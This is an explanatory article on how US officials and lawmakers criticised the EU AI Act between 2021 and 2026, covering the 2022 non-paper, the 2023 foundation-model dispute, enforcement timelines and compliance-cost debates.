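# US government criticism of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

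## What the AI Act is and how Washington could comment on it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024. It sets rules for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and separate rules for companies that develop the large models on which many of those systems run. Many of these companies are American, and US officials have commented on the law since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. At first they commented mostly in private, on successive drafts. Since January 2025 they have attacked the law more openly.

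### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and the European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly carry disclosure duties, so that people can learn that they are talking to a machine or looking at generated content. Everything else, such as spam filters, faces no requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group, but the estimate dates from the time of the proposal and counts systems without regard to how much they matter.

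A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control.

Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is on that list. Its "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has a good deal to do before the first sale. Under the final text of the Act, as the Council of the European Union published it, the provider must:

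- identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until what remains is acceptable;
- test the system against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance;
- use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination;
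- keep logs and technical documentation, give the employer clear instructions, and make human oversight possible.

For a CV sorter trained on a firm's past hiring decisions, the duty to examine data would mean checking, for instance, whether those decisions had disfavoured women. The provider also has to review the risks throughout the system's life, including after the sale.

A provider can exempt a system on the list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, perhaps because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify, and this ordinarily rules out software for ranking job applicants.

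None of this amounts to a government licence. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies. The maker of a CV sorter assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can check it later.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. Under the Act, a model such as the one behind ChatGPT becomes a "system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

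### Why the law reaches American companies

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". For example, an Ohio company might screen job applications with an AI system on its own servers and send the rankings to an employer in Munich. The Act would apply to the company even if it had sold no software in Europe, because the employer uses the rankings in Germany.

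The Commission's powers also extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, a limit that matters to a foreign government.

The maximum fines depend on a company's annual worldwide turnover, not on its sales in Europe. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of a high-risk provider's duties or of the rules for providers of general-purpose models. In each case the higher amount applies, which is the percentage for any company with a turnover above €500 million, including the largest American firms. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €7 billion for a banned practice and up to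 €3 billion for breaking the high-risk rules or the rules on models. For small companies that break the rules on AI systems, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

National authorities supervise most AI systems under the AI Act, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement between countries. National enforcement was slow to start. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states.

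The 2026 amendments moved more supervision to Brussels. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Large American firms often sell both a model and the products that run on it, so they now deal mainly with one European regulator. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, Washington's complaints about its conduct go to the Commission.

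The Act also has indirect influence. Nearly half the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research covered in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). Citing a law is weaker evidence of influence than changing a product because of it, but the finding helps explain why a foreign government might care how the EU writes the law even where it does not bind that government's companies.

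### How the law was made

The Commission proposes an EU law of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each amend the proposal and agree on their own version. Negotiators for the two institutions then bargain over a common text, with the Commission taking part.

The AI Act took more than three years to become law. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. European Sources Online records that the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

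These dates show which version of the Act each American document addressed. Washington sent its non-paper of October 2022 while the Council was working on its version. The State Department analysis that Bloomberg reported in October 2023 dealt with the Parliament's version, which added rules on foundation models. The Commission's original proposal, written a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, had no such rules. An American objection from before the law was final may therefore concern a clause that the final law does not contain. Criticism since January 2025 concerns the finished law, which the EU can only amend or apply more leniently.

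### The timetable in December 2026

The Act applies in stages. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendments, except the date for older models, which comes from the Commission's answers to frequently asked questions.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and duties on staff knowledge of AI |
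| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on models, bans and transparency; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
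| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

For a year, then, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

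The AI Office used its new position quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how far these had affected the EU.

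The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and have been delayed by sixteen months. The duties for AI in regulated products have been delayed by a year. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to technical standards, guidance and many national authorities being behind schedule. The events of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether American pressure also played a part.

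### The American starting point

In 2021 and 2022, the United States had no general federal statute on AI, and so no law comparable to the European draft. Agencies applied existing law in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed medical devices that contained AI, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforced laws against workplace discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission pursued unfair or deceptive business practices.

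For example, an American employer whose CV-sorting software screened out applicants by race or sex could face a discrimination claim afterwards, but no general federal rule required the software's developer to test its data or document its risks before selling it. The European approach puts much of the burden on the developer before the sale.

For AI in general, the federal government relied on voluntary guidance. Congress had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, to write a risk management framework. NIST circulated drafts in 2022 and published the first full version in January 2023. The framework describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. NIST cannot fine companies that choose not to use it. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of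 Rights*, from October 2022, did not bind companies either.

When US officials commented on the draft Act in 2022, their own framework was also still a draft. They could recommend a method for managing risk, but could not cite experience of enforcing one across the whole economy.

### The channels open to Washington

A foreign government has no vote at any stage of EU lawmaking, but it can talk to those who have one, or to the Commission.

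European legislators sought American views early. In 2021 Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who would help steer the Act through it, approached Rep. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat with a doctorate in mathematics who co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. Tudorache wanted to know how American policymakers saw AI's impact on workers, industry and society, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's Approach to Regulate AI Seen as Too Hasty for US*, which first ran in Roll Call in September 2023. Unlike the EU Act, McNerney's own AI in Government Act concerned expertise within federal agencies, not duties for private companies. The House passed it in 2020. The Senate did not pass it as a separate bill, but Congress enacted a version of it within a large spending law that December.

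From 1 to 4 November 2021, six members of the Parliament's special committee on AI visited Washington. Tudorache told Agence Europe that they had stressed "the European push for human-centric regulation for the digital domain". In his view, only a handful of US lawmakers engaged with AI until ChatGPT came out. McNerney recalled great interest in learning about AI, but also that attendance at caucus meetings fell markedly after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

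The European drafts were well advanced by the time more members of Congress took an interest. The Council had settled its position in December 2022, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer turned increasingly to AI only from April 2023, about two months before the Parliament's vote. The same year Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer scientist, objected that anything above the low-risk category would need "a permission slip from the government to use AI". This is largely wrong about the final law, under which most providers of systems on the Annex III list assess themselves. He followed with a better question about what happens when a company retrains a system that has already been through the process. Under the Act a substantial modification can require a new assessment, so the answer depends on how much the retraining changes the system. McNerney had almost the opposite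 complaint, that the European approach left too much out, including whom to sue when something goes wrong.

The executive branch had a standing forum for comment, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The US and the EU set it up on 15 June 2021, two months after the Commission's proposal, so that US cabinet members and EU commissioners could coordinate on trade and technology. AI was a regular subject. At the fourth ministerial meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager joined a panel on large AI models. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023) reports a debate on possible regulation and a joint call for more international cooperation. Two weeks later the Parliament adopted its version of the Act.

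That sequence suggests the TTC was a weak way to change the law. American officials met commissioners there, but from April 2021 the power to amend the draft lay with the Council and the Parliament. A government that wanted different wording also had to reach member states and members of the Parliament.

Diplomats usually comment on a foreign draft law through a démarche or a non-paper. A démarche is a formal statement of a government's views or requests, which an embassy or mission typically delivers on instructions from its capital. A non-paper is an unsigned document that sets out a government's views without formally committing it. Non-papers suit detailed work on a draft because officials can propose exact wording, see how others react and drop a point without publicly backing down. Outsiders depend on leaks to learn what non-papers contain, and much of what they know about the American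 requests of October 2022 comes from a leak.

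## The US non-paper of October 2022

The U.S. Government's leaked *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) is the fullest public record of early American objections to the AI Act. US officials wrote it in response to a draft by the Czech Republic, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and so led the drafting for the member states.

The non-paper, dated October 2022, went to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission, according to EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022). It repeated many ideas and much of the wording from comments the US had sent to EU lawmakers in March 2022. The March comments cannot have covered the draft articles on general-purpose AI, because France, which held the Council presidency before the Czechs, did not propose them until May.

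The Czech draft came in two parts. Member states discussed the first, covering most of Articles 1 to 29, on 22 September. The second, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 23 September and covers general-purpose AI and Articles 30 to 85. US officials wrote as if the second part did not exist, so at least two of their objections were partly out of date by October. They urged the Czechs to reconsider the duties on general-purpose AI, which the Czechs had just postponed, and objected to the phrase "digital sovereignty", which the Czechs had just replaced with "open strategic autonomy".

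The non-paper's tone was friendly. US officials praised the draft's "thoughtful architecture" and asked for changes within it, without asking the EU to abandon the law.

### Which systems the law should cover

The US government wanted a narrower definition of AI. It objected that the draft still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems", meaning software that follows instructions people have written, such as a program that rejects any loan applicant whose income is below a fixed amount. The Czech presidency of the Council of the EU had largely conceded this point in July, when its *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) excluded systems that only execute rules written by people. But the exclusion was in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, and US officials wanted such language in the binding definition.

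The non-paper suggested a definition from US federal rules as a model, but that definition was not obviously narrower than the draft Act's. It included any system that "solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning", among other abilities, which arguably covers an old-fashioned chess program with hand-written rules.

The second request concerned how systems are classified as high-risk. The EU draft listed dangerous uses in advance, while the US preferred to assess each system individually, looking at the sources of threat, the system's vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of the harm. Companies would be able to appeal a high-risk label. Under this approach, software that schedules interviews might avoid duties that apply to software that rejects candidates. A list is less precise, but companies can check it before they start building. US officials did not specify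 who would carry out the individual assessments, and a company assessing its own product has an interest in the result.

They also complained that the draft did not define "output" or "used in the Union", on which the law's reach abroad partly depends.

### Police, borders and source code

The non-paper first addresses cooperation between governments. Draft Article 2(4) exempted foreign authorities that used AI under international agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The US government considered this exemption too narrow because it left out border management and required a formal agreement. Much police cooperation happens without such an agreement, and new ones would take years.

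A US agency could fall under the Act if it ran travellers' records through a risk-scoring system and sent the scores to border guards in an EU country, because the guards would use the output in the EU. The agency could then have to give European regulators sensitive information about its methods. US officials warned that many agencies "will likely stop sharing" in such cases. They wanted a broader exemption for cooperation with democracies. As a fallback, they proposed that the EU accept risk assessments based on the NIST standards then under development, but only for this kind of cooperation between governments. They also asked for looser wording on live biometric identification, so that police could use it against a "credible" threat to a major public event instead of the "specific" threat the draft required.

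Draft Article 63(9) let national authorities see a high-risk system's source code when this was "necessary" to check compliance. The United States asked the EU to define "necessary", specify who decides, allow appeals and apply the same rules in every country. It wanted the code's owner to take part in the decision and be able to suggest other ways to check compliance. It also wanted authorities to protect any trade secrets they received, and to return or destroy them when they were no longer needed.

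### A voice in standards

Under EU product law, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Whoever writes the standard therefore has a large say in what the law means in practice. The Czech draft called for involving "relevant European stakeholders" in writing the standards. US officials wanted non-European standards organisations to be involved too, and European bodies to be free to adopt American standards in whole or in part.

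The non-paper also asked for the United States to be able to give input to the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises on how to apply the Act, and for "like-minded international partners" to join at least the board's stakeholder sub-group. It argued that this would help prevent trade barriers. It would also have given the US government a regular place in discussions about enforcing an EU law against American companies, among others.

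### General-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, and a model that can write poems or rank job applicants has no single intended use. France tried to fill the gap in May 2022 with three new articles, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. In outline:

- Article 4a limited the duties of general-purpose systems to those in Article 4b, apart from the Act's bans and transparency rules.
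- Article 4b applied selected high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk product. The provider would check its own compliance. It also had to cooperate with the companies building those products and give them information.
- Article 4c exempted a provider that had, in good faith, ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. If the provider learned of misuse, it had to act.

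The non-paper called the risk-management duties "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", arguing that suppliers "may have limited visibility" of how and in what setting customers later use a system.

For example, a software company in Lyon might build a CV-ranking tool on an American language model and sell it to employers. The American developer would know roughly what went into the model and how it performs on general tests. But it may not know the facts that risk management under the Act depends on, such as whether the tool is used to rank nurses, what instructions the tool gives the model, whether a recruiter checks the rankings, and who gets hired.

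Under the French text, the developer would have had to meet high-risk requirements because somebody might build a hiring tool with its product, even if nearly all its customers used it to write advertisements. The US proposed separating the responsibilities and liability of the "original manufacturer" from those of the companies that turn its product into high-risk AI. The company that built the hiring tool would then be responsible for it. US officials did not list the developer's remaining duties, but argued that they should reflect its control over the later use.

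If the Lyon company submitted identical CVs under male and female names and found that the tool ranked the women lower, it could remove the names, rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. It could not examine the training data to find the cause, or retrain the original model, and an update from the developer might undo its repair. Perrigo (2023) reports in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* that supporters of regulation argue that only the developers know how they trained their models and only they can change them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, warned that an exemption would spare the companies that make "extraordinarily important choices" about how models work.

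Limited visibility is a good reason not to make the developer assess the whole hiring tool, but the developer can still document its training data and test for common biases without knowing its customers. The US position was weakest on information. The United States asked the EU to delete Articles 4b(5) and 4c to the extent that they forced developers to share trade secrets or confidential business information, or else to clarify them. It also wanted developers to be paid for any disclosure. If the EU had deleted the provisions without replacing them, the Lyon company could have carried the responsibility with no legal right to the information it needed. Deleting Article 4c would also have removed the exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses, so clarification was probably better for American companies too.

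The Czech text of 23 September had made the dispute much less urgent. It deferred the requirements and directed the Commission to work out how they should apply, after a detailed impact assessment that considered technical feasibility. The Council kept this approach in its December position, but the final law has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### The resemblance to industry lobbying

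American companies had been making similar arguments for months. Google told the Commission in a paper of 11 July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper in September. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made it public. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model, but it admitted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also wanted the law to exclude minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions.

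On 27 September, ten industry associations led by the software lobby group BSA (2022) urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They argued that the proposals would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow AI adoption in Europe.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, calls the non-paper "back-up from Uncle Sam" for these companies. Schyns points to the similar arguments and to close ties between Washington and the industry. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had chaired a national commission advising the government on AI, with members from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Minutes from July 2021 also record Microsoft lobbyists discussing the EU and US positions on the draft with a senior Commission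 official.

This evidence shows that companies had access to officials and shared an interest with them, but not that a company wrote or requested any part of the non-paper. Officials and companies were reading the same draft articles, and a supplier's limited knowledge of its customers is a fairly obvious objection to them. Companies outside Big Tech had related worries. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that placing the full burden on open-source developers could discourage them from opening their models to scrutiny. Some member states had also told the Council in May that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI.

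The associations wanted general-purpose AI excluded from the law, whereas the US asked the EU to divide responsibility differently. The non-paper's long passage on police and border cooperation reflects the needs of government agencies more than those of software companies.

Whoever thought of it first, the proposal still favoured large American developers at the expense of their customers. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Schyns that lobbyists had asked some of its members to sign the BSA letter. The alliance advised them not to sign. It thought excluding general-purpose AI offered small companies no benefit.

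Schyns also suggests that the lobbying, including the "last-ditch push" from Washington, helped persuade the Council to postpone the question. The dates make it doubtful that the non-paper contributed. If EURACTIV's date of October is right, the postponement came first. Schyns says the US government shared the paper with the Czech Presidency in September, but even that leaves little time, since US officials were commenting on a text that member states discussed only on 22 September. The Czechs attributed their changes to written comments from member states, which were due on 2 September. Earlier American comments and company lobbying could have influenced those governments.

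In an official joint roadmap of December 2022, the EU and the US acknowledged that they might differ on who should be responsible for assessing risk and on the balance between voluntary and binding measures.

### What the adopted law gave Washington

The table compares the American requests, other than those on general-purpose AI, with the Act as adopted in 2024. The last column names others who sought or had already drafted a similar change, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), which set out its position in *AI Act updated position* (November 2022). A dash means that that paper contains no similar request.

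| US request | Adopted law | Result | Who else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt more cooperation between governments | Article 2(4) no longer requires a formal agreement, but covers only law enforcement and judicial cooperation, and requires safeguards for rights | Partly met | – |
| Allow live biometric identification against "credible" threats | Article 5(1)(h) requires a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable | Partly met | – |
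| One EU-wide rule on such identification | Article 5(5) lets each member state decide whether to allow it | Refused | – |
| Define "output" and "used in the Union" | Article 3 defines neither | Refused | – |
| Narrow the definition of AI | Article 3(1) covers systems that infer how to produce outputs; only a recital excludes rules written solely by people | Partly met | AmCham EU, Czech Presidency |
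| Assess risk case by case | Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people | Partly met | AmCham EU, OpenAI, Czech Presidency |
| Allow appeals against a high-risk label | No special appeal; ordinary legal remedies apply | Refused | – |
| Define "necessary" access to source code, and give owners a say and an appeal | Article 74(13) makes access a last resort, but adds none of these | Refused | – |
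| Protect trade secrets and destroy them after use | Article 78 requires confidentiality, security measures and deletion of data no longer needed | Met | – |
| Give the US a voice at the AI Board | Article 65 reserves membership for EU countries; the Board may invite outside experts | Refused | – |
| Open up standards work and accept non-European standards | Article 40 mentions "all relevant stakeholders" and international standards, but only European standards give a presumption of compliance | Partly met | – |
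| Let films disclose deepfakes in the credits | Article 50(4) requires only disclosure that does not spoil the work | Met | Czech Presidency, in a recital |
| Avoid conflicts with laws on products such as medical devices | Article 8(2) lets companies combine tests and paperwork, but both laws apply | Partly met | – |
| Allow time to prepare outside assessors | Article 113 delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by three years | Met | – |

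The EU made concessions most readily when they had little effect on its institutions, as with deleting old data or labelling films. It refused to give the US government a place on the Board or companies a role in decisions about their own source code. The non-paper may not have caused the changes that did bring the law closer to the US position. The Czech presidency was already narrowing the definition of AI, and its September draft exempted systems from high-risk status if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

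The 2026 postponement showed that US officials were right to worry about timing. They had warned that standards and test methods were still being developed, and that products would reach the EU market late if assessors were not ready.

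## The dispute over AI models in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position on the AI Act. The Council's text left the Commission to decide later what the law would require of general-purpose AI. The Parliament had yet to vote, and over the next six months its members drafted binding duties for companies that develop such models. Those duties became the main American complaint about the Act in 2023.

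### What the Parliament added

The Parliament used "foundation model" to mean a model that is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can be adapted to many tasks. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes the developer's duties under Article 28b of the Parliament's text. The developer would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that during development it had identified and reduced its model's foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model.

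The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists further duties for developers of generative AI such as ChatGPT. They would have to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted data used for training. The Parliament adopted the text of the act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

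France's 2022 draft had tied a developer's duties to the chance that customers would use its model in a high-risk product. The Parliament dropped that link, so the American developer behind the Lyon company's CV-ranking tool would have had to look for risks in its model before it had any customers. The Lyon company would then have received documents it needed for its own checks.

### The meeting in Luleå

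Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to the TTC meeting in Luleå in May 2023 without an agreed US position on the Parliament's proposals. Some White House and Commerce Department officials supported strong rules for products such as ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU’s AI Rules*. National security officials and some in the State Department thought aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage.

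American business had been clearer. In March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had written to the five co-chairs of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), three of them American, asking the EU to return to regulating specific uses of AI. It also wanted regulators to test the outputs of AI systems without access to their source code or training data.

US officials were conciliatory in public. Raimondo said that American and European interests were aligned, and Blinken spoke of "the fierce urgency of now" (NY1, *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct*, 2023). In a joint statement, both sides reaffirmed a "risk-based approach" and issued a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions (White House, 2023). "Risk-based approach" was easy to agree on because it did not settle whether the risk lay in a model or in its use.

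The main announcement was a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. Vestager, for the Commission, promised a draft within weeks. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) quotes her as saying that the Act would take effect in two to three years "in the best possible case", while the technology was developing "by the month". The topics to be covered included risk audits and transparency, and the two sides planned to put the code to the G7 group of large democracies. Blinken described its purpose as "minding the gap" until governments could legislate, according to Ford's *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (2023). Neither he nor Vestager presented it as a replacement for the law. The G7 published a code for developers of advanced AI that October.

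Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German start-up Aleph Alpha, spoke at Luleå. He asked the EU to limit regulation to what was necessary and said that uncertainty about the rules was already slowing development in Europe. His company later had more influence on the outcome than anyone on the American side of the panel.

Blinken was less conciliatory in private. At a meeting with Commission officials in Sweden, he objected to some of the Parliament's proposals on generative AI. Bloomberg did not report this until October, and did not say which proposals he objected to.

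### The State Department analysis

On 6 October 2023, Bloomberg reported on documents in which the State Department set out its objections to the Parliament's version of the law. The report survives in a reprint, the Borneo Bulletin's *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*. Bloomberg called the documents Washington's most detailed position on the law but did not publish them in full, so the public knows them from a few quotations and paraphrases.

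The department had several complaints:

- Some rules rested on terms that were "vague or undefined".
- The Parliament regulated how companies develop models, whereas the US preferred to regulate the risks of how people use them.
- The costs of compliance would favour companies with the resources to cover them and hurt smaller ones.
- The rules would probably discourage investment in AI research and commercialisation in the EU, because training large language models already takes so many resources. They could dampen productivity growth and drive jobs and investment elsewhere.

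The department had attached a line-by-line edit of certain provisions and sent the package to European counterparts in the preceding weeks. Bloomberg did not reproduce the edits or say which terms the department found vague. The duty to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy is a plausible candidate, since a developer could not easily know which tests would satisfy it.

Washington's complaint about costs was unusual, because rules that favoured the largest companies would have benefited mostly American ones. Those companies had nonetheless lobbied for lighter rules, so they presumably expected to lose more than they gained. US officials framed the complaint as a warning about Europe's economy, and many Europeans agreed. TNW's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023) reports that executives of large European companies wrote in June that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's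 competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

Bloomberg also found that Washington had sent the EU mixed messages. The US had pushed back against the original proposal in 2021, but some American officials had since come to view mandatory rules more favourably. One person familiar with the comments said the department offered them in a spirit of cooperation. The department and the Commission declined to comment.

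### Congress and Tudorache's replies

The criticism from Congress was broader and less tied to the text. Obernolte's "permission slip" remark, made at an event of the technology trade group TechNet, was about sorting all AI into risk categories. Hadrien Pouget, a researcher writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, had answered criticism of that kind in the spring. He pointed out that the Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, so a regulator can hold a medical device and a CV sorter to different standards.

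McNerney, who had left Congress by then, was right that the Act did not settle liability, but the EU was handling that question separately. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on product liability, which expressly covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

After holding a forum with technology executives on 13 September 2023, Schumer said that the EU had moved too fast, according to Axios. When Axios put the remark to Tudorache later that month, he disagreed: "I think we moved just in time." He had noticed a change in Congress over the previous nine months, and said that the Senate was now having the conversations the Parliament had had three years earlier.

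Tudorache was sceptical of the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had made to the White House in July on managing the risks of their models. He called them a good start that "will not suffice". He said the EU had once relied on a voluntary code against misinformation on social media and had learned six or seven years later that voluntary compliance alone achieved nothing. He expected the American rules to end up close to the European ones, though organised by sector.

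Tudorache gave the interview before Bloomberg's report appeared, so he was not publicly responding to the State Department analysis. But he met State Department officials on that visit, at about the time the department was circulating its comments. He was already firm that the EU had to include rules for foundation models, "whether the big companies like it or not".

### Can rules on use reach risks in the model?

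The State Department's preference for regulating the use of AI works well where someone identifiable is responsible for that use. A company that sells hiring software knows what its product is for and can test it on CVs, and a regulator can find the company. Testing the underlying model in advance for everything customers might do with it would cost more and reveal less.

This approach is hard to apply to general models because many of their uses fit no category. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Roll Call, in the article the Heinrich Böll Foundation supported, that ChatGPT could "dispense medical advice or write a screenplay". If a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a computer network, no hospital or employer is involved that would have a duty to assess the risk. The developer can train the model to refuse, but rules for high-risk uses would not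 require this. Copyright is an even clearer case because the developer copies the works before anyone uses the model.

Some faults also spread from a model to the products built on it. If a thousand companies build on a biased model, each has to find the bias itself, whereas the developer would only have to look once. The department's argument was therefore a good reason not to apply the same broad duties to every foundation model, however small, but a weak reason to have no duties for models at all.

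The US government did not keep to its own principle either. The commitments of July 2023 covered testing models before release. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued less than four weeks after the Bloomberg report, required developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. This was a binding rule on development, though it only required reporting. It made Tudorache's prediction of convergence seem correct until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

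### Who pays for compliance

Bloomberg quoted no State Department figure for the cost of compliance. The best-known estimates date from 2021 and are for high-risk systems, because the draft had no rules for models at the time.

The Commission's impact assessment of April 2021 relied on a study it had commissioned from outside researchers, who priced the staff time needed for each requirement. The assessment put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) reached a far higher figure from much of the same data. It estimated that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which would cut its profits by 40%. Mueller's employer, the Center for Data Innovation, belongs to the Information Technology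 and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that large technology companies help fund. Researchers from CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the high figure assumed a company would have to build a quality management system from nothing.

The disagreement is largely about that fixed cost, and the State Department's argument on this had merit. A bill of €400,000 is 4% of turnover for a company that turns over €10 million, but negligible for Microsoft. A start-up selling its first product is also among the companies least likely to have a quality management system already.

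But the department was objecting to rules for foundation models, which few small companies train. A company that can afford to train a large model can usually afford to document it. The Parliament's rules would have given more information to the far more numerous small companies that build on other people's models, and the European Digital SME Alliance had seen no benefit for its members in exempting the developers. A few European start-ups were exceptions because they trained their own models.

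In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argued that the Act falls hardest on American companies, which is nearly the reverse of the 2023 warning. Nagrath argues from market shares and maximum fines and does not estimate compliance costs. American chatbots have more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Microsoft's AI business had annual revenue of about $13 billion, compared with $281.7 billion for the whole company. Because fines are based on total turnover, the 7% maximum for banned practices would be about $19.7 billion, more than Microsoft's AI revenue. The 3% maximum for breaking the rules on models would be less, at about $8.5 billion. A company that complies with the law pays neither. Both warnings could be true, since large companies may pay most in total and small ones most in proportion to their size.

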